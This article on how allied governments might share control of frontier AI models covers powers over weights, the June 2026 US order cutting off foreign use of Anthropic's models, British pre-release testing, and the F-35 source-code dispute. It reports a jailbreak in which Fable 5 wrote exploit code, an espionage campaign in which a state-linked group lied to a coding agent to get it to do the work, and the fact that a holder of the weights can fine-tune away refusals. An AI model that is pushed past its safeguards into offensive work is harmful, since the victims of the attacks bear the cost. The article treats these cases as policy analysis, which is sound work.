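# Shared control of frontier AI models among allied governments

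## What allied governments would be sharing

Under shared control of a frontier AI model, two or more allied governments divide the powers over an advanced AI system that only one of them hosts. Such arrangements exist so far mainly in proposals. Interest in them comes from the concentration of supply in two countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced systems, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. Even Britain depends on foreign models. DeepMind began in London, but it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its most capable models are American products. A government can have strong universities, experienced cyber agencies and a close alliance with Washington and still have little say over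 how the models it relies on change, who else uses them, or when they are withdrawn.

### Models, weights and copies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model that counted as frontier last year may not count today. Governments that wanted a more precise definition have based it on the amount of computation used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives 10²⁶ operations as the threshold that had by then become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. Computation is a rough substitute for what the model can do, which is what governments care about but often learn only after training.

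A model is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, given by a number called a weight. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Developers set a model's weights by training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first and most expensive stage, in which the network works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the finished weights further on a smaller body of material, such as medical images or texts in a national language. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of the training programme for a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of fine-tuning a freely available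 model for a national language in the single-digit millions. In inference, the engineers' term for running a model, the chips use the weights to compute an answer to a question but do not change them.

Developers also build safeguards by fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters that check what users send and what the model returns. The filters are separate software on the company's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them. Trained refusals are part of the weights and are copied with them, but a new holder can remove them with further fine-tuning.

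Model weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, unlike most things that allies have shared. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a 1.56-terabyte download that fits on one ordinary hard disk (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A copy works exactly as well as the original and needs no spare parts, whereas a second fighter aircraft costs nearly as much as the first and keeps its owner dependent on the maker for parts.

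Nobody can reliably recall a copy, either. An owner can count the missiles a partner returns, but a partner that returns a disk may have kept a copy. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats such a release as irreversible, because anyone who has the weights can alter, host or pass them on without the developer seeing it. The developer also can no longer monitor use or trace an abuse to its source, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A confidential transfer to one allied government is a much smaller step than publication, because the recipient is known, has signed an agreement and has a reputation to lose. But once the file has arrived, the sender is in the same technical position as a developer that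 has published its weights, and has to rely on the recipient's word or on special hardware.

A copy of a model is of little use to a state without a data centre to run it. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends installations of sixty-four or more AI chips. A partner that receives no new versions will also slowly fall behind the frontier, even though its copy works as well as ever. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

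### Six separable powers

Governments usually argue about "access", but the word is too coarse. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, objects that terms such as "trusted partner" are political labels used in place of technical ones. It is more useful to ask which of six powers a government has and whose permission each one depends on. Here, the host state is the country whose law governs both the developer and the place where the weights are stored. The custodian is whoever physically holds the weights, which today is nearly always the company that trained them.

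| Power | What it allows | Who normally has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Giving the model tasks and receiving its output | Customers whom the company and the host state accept |
| Inspect | Testing the model, or examining its weights, training and safeguards | The company; governments and outside testers to varying depths |
| Hold | Keeping a working copy of the weights | The company |
| Update or switch off | Replacing, altering or retiring a model that others rely on (update authority) | The company, subject to orders from the host state |
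| Fine-tune | Changing the model's knowledge or behaviour by further training | The company; customers where it offers the service |
| Veto a use | Stopping another party from using the model for some purpose | The company through its terms of service; the host state through its law |

A hypothetical case shows how a government can hold some of these powers without the others. Suppose the cyber agency of a mid-sized ally pays a foreign company for a model and uses it to search for flaws in the software of hospitals and power stations. The agency can use the model and inspect it a little by sending it test questions, but it sees neither the weights nor the training. Then the company installs a new version, which refuses to write the attack code the agency needs to check whether a flaw is real. The agency has no update authority, so it can only complain or adapt. It would like to fine-tune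 the model on records of past intrusions, and the company sells this service, but the agency would have to send the records to servers under foreign law. Meanwhile, the host state's intelligence service may be using the same model to look for flaws in the ally's ministries. The agency has no veto over that and would probably never hear of it.

If the host state places a copy of the model in a data centre on the ally's soil, the agency can keep working even if the company cuts off the service. It can also fine-tune the model and remove refusals that annoyed it, whatever the licence permits, because nobody outside the building would see. The host state may have meant only to let the ally hold the model, but it has also given the ally the power to run and modify it, and has lost its own power to switch it off. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses hardware that could keep weights locked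 even in use, which might restore some of the separation between these powers. Without such hardware, a ban on fine-tuning by a partner that holds the weights depends almost entirely on the partner keeping its promise.

Letting a partner use a model also leaks some of its capabilities, though less than sharing the weights does. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the Safety Report notes that this can spread advanced capabilities even when the teacher's weights remain private. A partner whose service contract allows extensive use therefore has some means of building a partial imitation.

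A veto is worth little without inspection, because a government that cannot see how others use the model learns of a proposed use only from the party that wants to go ahead. The formal versions of a veto are the dual-key arrangement, in which two governments must both act before something happens, and the threshold rule, which requires approval from at least *k* of *n* parties.

Governments already grant and refuse some of these powers separately. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, but it has no right to a copy of a model and no guarantee of service. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, but only as long as others allow it. *Locked in*, published in November 2026 by the British think tank IPPR, says that the United States had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute. In October,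 *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) had summarised press reports that the White House had reversed its decision to block British testing.

### One company, one host state

At present, a partner state, meaning an ally that uses a model without hosting it, gets a service by contract. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the partner's officials send requests over a network and the weights never leave the company's servers. The contract binds the company but not the host government, whose orders to the company can override it. In June 2026, for example, a US directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that customers usually have no contractual remedy in such a case because the provider is obeying the law. China could restrict its own companies' models in the same way.

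It is also difficult for partners to find out what the host state's rules are. The US government has a framework for reviewing frontier models before release but had not published it by October 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns.

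Partners want continuity of supply first of all. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that they negotiate for it as states do for energy, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supply stops. Partners also want assurance that the model does what its maker claims and contains nothing hostile, which requires some power to inspect it. They also want a say in how the technology is governed. IPPR worries about Britain being unable to regulate a dangerous technology on its own terms, a problem that uninterrupted access would not solve. Defence ministries call the fuller ambition operational sovereignty, meaning the ability to operate, maintain and adapt a system without asking the supplier each time.

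A partner's bargaining power depends on what it would have if it left. For most states, that is an open-weight model running on domestic chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost of the necessary data centre at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while keeping up with frontier training would cost billions and more every year.

The host state's fears mostly concern the weights. A thief who took them could erase what *AI Security Priorities* describes as potentially years of technological advantage, then remove the safeguards and pass the model on. Each additional holder of the weights gives thieves another target. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none of the companies developing these models met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The host also fears that partners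 will misuse the model, or gradually erode its lead by learning from what they hold. A host might therefore let partners use and test a model extensively but refuse to give them a copy.

### Misuse and defection

The Safety Report defines misuse as the deliberate use of AI systems to cause harm (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The familiar case is misuse by an outsider. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told the company's coding agent that the group was doing defensive testing, then had the agent carry out an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group had no copy of the model's weights and used the model as a customer would.

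Any member of an alliance, including a host government, might misuse a shared model. Misuse here means deliberately turning the model against people the arrangement should protect, including the government's own citizens and the other members, or using it for a purpose the members have agreed to rule out. RUSI describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over the use of frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly opposed to the Trump administration, raises the hypothetical case of a president secretly giving one political party early use of a new model before an election. It has no evidence that this has happened, but any government that decides on access under unpublished rules could do it.

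The definition will not settle every case. An intelligence operation that one member considers lawful may outrage another, and if the members have never agreed on which purposes are forbidden, there may be no answer to whether it counts as misuse. Belfield suggests that a joint project of the United States and its allies could be less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. More governments would be watching, but more would also have the means to misuse the model, and it is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

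Defection means breaking a shared arrangement, whether by secretly misusing the model, copying it, or leaving to act alone. Defection and misuse overlap, but they are different. A partner that copies the weights as insurance and never runs them has defected, though it hasn't harmed anyone yet. A host that uses a model it alone controls to spy on its own citizens has misused the model, but it hasn't defected if there was no arrangement to break. A host can defect as easily as a partner, by cutting off allies it had promised to supply.

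Allies have quarrelled over several of these powers before, though over machines that could not be copied as easily as model weights. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent, but in 1946 Congress barred the sharing of American atomic secrets, and Britain built its own bomb. Around 1960, American Thor missiles stood on British airfields under a dual-key arrangement. In the 2000s Britain pressed the United States for the source code of the F-35 fighter, and in 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the same programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis even after it stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

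## How access to another country's model is granted and withdrawn

A foreign government can use a frontier model by contract only if the developer accepts it as a customer and the host state allows the sale. For American allies, US permission had been close to a formality, because the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In June 2026, however, the department cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. Over the next four months, the US government restored access in stages, helped choose who could try new models first, and temporarily kept new models from Britain's official testers.

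### Project Glasswing and its European members

In early April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most human specialists. The company did not have good enough safeguards for a general release, so it limited access to organisations that would use the model to repair important software. It expected other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months and wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

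On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, based in more than fifteen countries. It picked those whose software would do the most harm if an attacker got into it. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others in the weeks before the expansion, but it still chose the members itself.

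The announcement names no European body, and EU officials were not yet using Mythos, although press reports from that week could suggest they were. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company was about to give access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. According to Reuters (2026), the European Commission referred only to "potential future access". Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* records that an ENISA official confirmed a few days later that the agency had no active access. The two sides still had to agree on terms. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* says it was unresolved how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported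 that the Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5. Anthropic had a newer version by then, but ENISA did not get it.

Britain was further ahead. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the country's AI Security Institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and its sister model, Fable, before their release. The Next Web reported that some British financial institutions had recently received Mythos as well. A headline in Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026) included NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, in the June expansion, but it relied on unnamed sources and described a plan. When the US order came ten days later, British testers and some British firms had used a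 Mythos model, ENISA had an offer of access, and the other European newcomers had used the model for a few days at most.

### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter immediately required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because the department privately informs one company of a new licence requirement. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*,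 the department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

Anthropic switched both models off for all users, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a Canadian in Seattle also counted as a foreign person. One peer said in the House of Lords that the notice was less than ninety minutes.

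The breadth of the shutdown may have helped the allies, because American firms lost the models too. By Sunday, DW reported, more than 170 technology executives had signed an open letter warning that the order deprived cyber defenders of their strongest tools while China's capabilities advanced. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have hurt mainly foreigners, and there would have been much less domestic pressure. A developer that builds a good nationality check to avoid another global shutdown also makes it politically easier for its government to cut off only its allies.

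Lutnick did not explain the order in detail. The regulation he cited covers the risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but he did not say what those services would do with Fable or Mythos. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

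Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said that the flaws were minor and already known, that no safeguard in the industry can stop every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to its competitors would halt nearly all new releases. It then ran the Amazon test on eight other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight could write the same demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. However, the company ran these tests itself to assess its own product. When it first replied, the government had given it only verbal evidence.

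Anthropic's case is also weaker for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which the company describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose. Anthropic did not object to the power itself, and said that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in statute, open and based on technical facts.

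### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act, lets the department tell a company that a sale needs a licence because of the military-intelligence risk. Both powers concern exports, and it is doubtful that giving foreign users access to a model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers.

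American law defines "export" broadly. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, a "deemed export". But this rule applies only if the engineer releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and that the department said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, put remote use of cloud software outside export control. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

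The government's best argument is probably that selling a model's answers comes close to selling the technology if a foreign laboratory can train on those answers to imitate the model, a technique called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, this is unconvincing because the regulations expressly exclude compiled code from the rule on deemed exports, even though programmers can, with a lot of work, recover source code from it. The argument is stronger as policy than as law, since Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

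Whether an answer from a server counts as an export matters to allies because it determines how far the host state's existing powers go. Few lawyers would doubt that the United States can stop a company from sending weights abroad. If it can also treat each answer as an export, one official can withdraw by private letter the permission under which any foreign ministry, bank or hospital uses an American model. An American customer of Fable 5 with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. A week later the department lifted the controls on that model.

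Other parts of the US government had little more say in the order than the allies did. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick with questions six days after the order.

### Allies ask to be let back in

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Another official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", in a story now available as Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*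 (2026).

A jailbreak works as well in London as anywhere else, so the official's reasoning holds if the fault was in the model. But a jailbreak works just as well in Chicago, and the order did not forbid Americans to use the model. If the danger lay in who the users were, users in a close ally were the obvious people to exempt. Officials told reporters that any relaxation was more likely to apply worldwide than to Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

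The G7 summit opened at Evian in France on Monday 15 June, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several member countries suggested to Lutnick a "trusted partners" scheme to give allied nations or companies access to the most advanced American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes this as a conversation between officials, with no text or agreement. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" in relying on a single provider for critical systems.

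An ally's government has more say if such a scheme admits countries rather than companies. If the scheme admits a country, that country's government can decide which of its hospitals and agencies need the model most, and it can appeal to the country's status in the scheme if access stops. If the scheme admits individual companies, the host state can give access to a foreign bank but not to the ministry that supervises it, and the ally's government has no formal role.

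Eleven days after the dinner, on 26 June, Lutnick began allowing access company by company, starting with American companies. He wrote to Anthropic that it could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations from the licence requirement. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at a listed American power company, but not at a French one. Fable 5, the safer of the two models, remained unavailable to everyone.

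The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers around the world got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before, so foreign customers got back a slightly different product. The company and the US government had settled the terms between themselves. Anthropic promised Washington earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It made no matching promises to allied governments, although it hoped the arrangement might become a template for international coordination.

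Foreign members of Anthropic's Glasswing programme were still waiting for access to Mythos 5 after the US licence requirement ended. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) and Anthropic's announcement agree that the department had removed the restrictions on both models. But Anthropic also said there that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to bring in the wider group of domestic and international Glasswing partners.

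### The White House and the list of early users

While the order was in force, the US government was setting up a more regular way to influence releases. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the same day as the Glasswing expansion, provides for secret tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing it more widely, first to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government select together, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains. The whole process is voluntary, and a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses that the executive order creates no compulsory licensing.

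OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the US government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared the broad launch on 8 July, according to reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could have the newest models. ChinaTechNews' reprint of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a denial from a White House official, who said the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

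Both accounts could be true. The executive order gives nobody a legal veto, but a company that had just watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best product in an afternoon would hesitate to refuse a request about who gets access. For a foreign government, this informal arrangement may be worse than a licensing law, under which it could read the criteria, support an application and perhaps appeal. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company and the US government can each say they are waiting for the other to decide, which leaves the ally with no decision to contest.

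### British testing stops and starts

The AI Security Institute's early access to American models had always depended on the companies' goodwill. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report, which said that this had never happened with a major model before and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation beyond saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to add others.

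At first this could be seen as one company's choice, particularly since the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Then on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy, and notes that a British official confirmed the report. An administration official told Politico that the aim was to make US systems secure before partners received the models and, when asked why, said "Because they're American companies".

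The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws is a danger to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and a government will want to repair its own systems first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and they stay exposed while their government's experts wait for access. The delay also hurts the United States if British testers would have caught something American testers missed. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, and called Anthropic's decision a worrying precedent.

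Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought the withholding was only the beginning. In McBride's view, the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a network of foreign institutes that depends on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on Britain's AI institute for more than two years "unserious".

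If the Telegraph is right, the request lasted less than a month in its original form. The newspaper reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give Britain models before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026) notes that neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately responded to requests for comment. So, at least in public, Britain learned of both the request and its withdrawal largely through the press. The report of the reversal mentions no written commitment that would prevent another request with the next model.

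### What a partner can do about it

The United States ended foreign access to Fable 5 with one letter, in a few hours. Restoring it took nineteen days, and ENISA waited more than three months to use Mythos after being offered it. Withdrawing access is faster because the host state only has to order one company to stop, while restoring access requires agreement on safeguards, security and who may use the model.

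The June shutdown was sudden, but it did less damage than it might have. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few foreign institutions can have depended on it heavily, and Anthropic's older models kept running. A hospital that lost Fable 5 could go back to the model it had used the week before. An order would be far more disruptive if it covered all of a company's models, or a model that an agency had built its systems around for two years.

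None of the affected allies appears to have had a say beforehand. Britain was as well placed as any of them, since its institute had tested both models before release and worked with the country's cyber agency to advise British companies on the risks. The government therefore knew about the models, but it had no part in the decision. After the order, the minister could tell the Lords only that Britain was in touch with the US government and monitoring the situation. Britain asked for special treatment without success. Fable 5 returned worldwide because Anthropic negotiated with Washington, while American customers pressed for the same result.

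The European Union has a legal power that Britain lacks. In the spring, when Anthropic was reluctant to give EU institutions Mythos, a Commission spokesman said that the AI Office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August (reported in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA did get Mythos 5 in September, but Anthropic had already made its offer in May, so the new powers may have had little to do with it. The powers also work best against a company that wants to sell in Europe. If a developer keeps its strongest model for American organisations, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office has no European sale to put conditions on, and fining the developer for obeying an American security order would start a dispute between governments.

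Some British critics want a similar law. One peer asked the government to give the institute statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches, and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute has "no teeth" when it relies on companies to volunteer their models. Compulsory testing would stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it would not oblige the company to sell there and could not override a US order not to.

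Ministers preferred to seek leverage by supplying technologies that others cannot do without. They told the Lords that this is what sovereignty means, and pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. If American developers came to need British chips, the US government would have something to lose by cutting off Britain's access to their models, but such dependence is years away at best. Another peer proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, train a British model for millions of pounds. That model would be much weaker than Mythos, but the US government could not switch it off.

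In the short run, a second supplier is the most useful protection. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it had access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's tests suggest that several models would have served as well as Fable 5 for routine defensive work. Having two American suppliers protects a partner against an order aimed at one company, as in June, but not against a request made to both, as in September.

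## What a partner may inspect: source code, weights and test access

British officials who test an American model see only what the developer chooses to show them. Britain sought a firmer right to inspect an earlier American technology, the software of the F-35 fighter. For years its ministers asked for the source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into machine instructions. The aircraft has about eight million lines of it.

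### Britain asks for the F-35 code

According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2010), Britain committed $2 billion to the F-35's development in 2001, about eight per cent of the estimated cost. This made it the only one of eight foreign partners at "Level 1", the rank with the most influence over the design and the most access to the technology. An exchange of letters with the US defence secretary in January 2001 also allowed Britain to set up its own support for the aircraft. Geoff Hoon, the British defence secretary, told Parliament that this would include a "design authority", a body with the power to approve design changes (Hansard, 2001).

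British planners wanted the F-35's source code mainly so that they could change the aircraft themselves. An air force that buys a new missile has to alter the programs that aim and release it, and without the code it has to ask the supplier to do the work. In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee wanted Britain to be able to maintain and upgrade the F-35 independently, and doubted that Britain should stay in the programme without assurances that it could (Moore, Young and colleagues, *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, 2010).

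In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, took the demand to Washington and said Britain would not be able to buy the aircraft without the technology. The Washington Times (2006) reported that the order was for about 150 aircraft and worth $21 billion. Drayson said Britain had a "Plan B" and would use it if there was no agreement by the end of the year. He gave no details, but many expected a naval version of the Typhoon, which Britain built with European partners, or the French Rafale. Australian officials gave Congress a similar ultimatum that week, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

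On 26 May President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the F-35 and would keep operational sovereignty over it. According to Space Daily's *Bush, Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), American officials said the British could now adapt the aircraft without calling in US technicians. The announcement did not specify what Britain would be given for these tasks, and officials still had eight points to settle. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, would still need a US export licence for each transfer of technology, although Flight International expected an agreement between the governments to guarantee approval.

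Tom Burbage, a Lockheed vice-president, suggested that Britain would need to make fewer of its own changes to the F-35 than it feared. Britain had bought design authority for an earlier aircraft, the Harrier II, and had made more than forty urgent upgrades to it. Burbage told Warwick, a Flight International reporter, that all but a handful of these were meant to help the Harrier work with American forces, which the F-35 would do from the start. He also said Britain did not plan to buy design authority for the F-35. Lockheed had an interest in keeping the work, but if he was right about Britain's plans, Britain had given up the strongest form of control before the argument over the code ended.

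In July the two defence ministries signed a statement of principles. The next step was a set of classified annexes on particular technologies, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009). In October Congress added a non-binding clause encouraging the Pentagon to share F-35 technology with Britain, as far as both countries' security interests allowed. By December the Commons committee was still not satisfied, and it advised the government to put most of its effort and money into an alternative aircraft if the assurances did not arrive that month. FlightGlobal reported that Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme.

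Drayson signed the memorandum for the next phase on 12 December and said the United States had given the necessary assurances. The Ministry of Defence defined operational sovereignty as control over the essential aspects of the aircraft, including the ability to repair it, upgrade it and certify it as safe to fly. Jon Schreiber, the Pentagon's director of international programmes for the F-35, told Flight International that a few things remained for the middle of 2007. Britain had not yet formally committed to buying the aircraft, and the government later told the committee it would watch American progress "very closely" before doing so, DefenceTalk reported.

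In November 2009 Schreiber told Reuters that the United States would not give the source code to any partner. It would instead set up a "reprogramming facility" to develop the software and send out upgrades. Defense Industry Daily noted that it was unclear on what terms allies could use the facility and whether Lockheed could delay upgrades that might help a competitor's products.

American officials had a security reason for refusing. An observer quoted in DoDBuzz's *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) asked who the European nationals working for British contractors were and how Washington could trust them. Moore, Young and colleagues describe a 2008 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, who found that unauthorised access at BAE Systems, the main British contractor, might have compromised F-35 technology. But the inspector general mostly criticised the Pentagon's own checks.

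Britain did not renew its threat to leave. In December 2009 the Ministry of Defence said it had the F-35 data it needed "at this stage of the programme" and was confident of getting what it would need later. The Reuters story *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes* quotes the ministry as saying that this remained the basis of the 2006 agreements.

### What Britain received

Public accounts disagree about whether Britain got any of the code. Moore, Young and colleagues wrote in 2010 conference slides that Britain "got access to JSF source codes in 2006". *Joint Strike Fighter Systems*, an analysis of the aircraft's software, says the United States is believed to have kept the code and promised Britain priority for upgrades by American engineers, but that the details are classified.

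The best evidence comes from *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (Moore, Ito and colleagues, 2011), which reports interviews with sixteen British officials and industry staff. An employee of one company said it was getting the code it needed, after some difficulty. Another company had planned on getting none, and either found complicated ways around the problem or left the work to American firms. A third had never been given access to the software. One interviewee thought the government had better access than industry. An official said Britain had received what it needed so far, but another doubted it would get everything it needed later, even though some agreements were in writing.

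These accounts are consistent if the United States released particular pieces of code for particular jobs and kept the rest. The ministry's statement also fits, since the ministry said it had the "data" it needed and did not say that it had the code. But the annexes are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which pieces Britain received, who may read them or whether Britain may change them. The public record shows that Britain got a promise of operational sovereignty and some technical data, and that the Pentagon publicly refused to release the source code to any partner.

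The British government still says it has operational sovereignty. Pollard (2025), in *F-35 Aircraft*, a parliamentary answer, described this as freedom to operate the aircraft at a time and place of Britain's choosing and to locate critical capabilities in the UK. Coaker (2026), in *F-35 Aircraft*, repeated the answer when asked about an alleged "kill switch". Neither minister mentioned the ability to upgrade the aircraft, which was part of the 2006 promise. The answers are short, so the omission may mean little. But a partner that accepts a general phrase instead of a list of rights can find it hard to show later that it has lost one of them.

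Other partners asked for more specific commitments. Norway got one to fit its own missile to the F-35, and Israel got one that a range of its electronic warfare equipment would work with the aircraft. Britain also kept the software for the vertical-landing system, which used technology it had historically controlled. According to *Joint Strike Fighter Systems*, none of this required the United States to give up sole control of the source code.

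A partner without the source code may have to reveal its own secrets. One British official expected the Americans to refuse to give the F-35 software to MBDA, the European maker of the Meteor missile, and to ask for the Meteor software so that they could fit the missile to the aircraft themselves. A government that tests an AI model on a foreign company's servers has a similar problem, because the company could read its test questions. Its best questions about biological weapons or weaknesses in its own networks may be secret.

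### Why weights are harder to read than code

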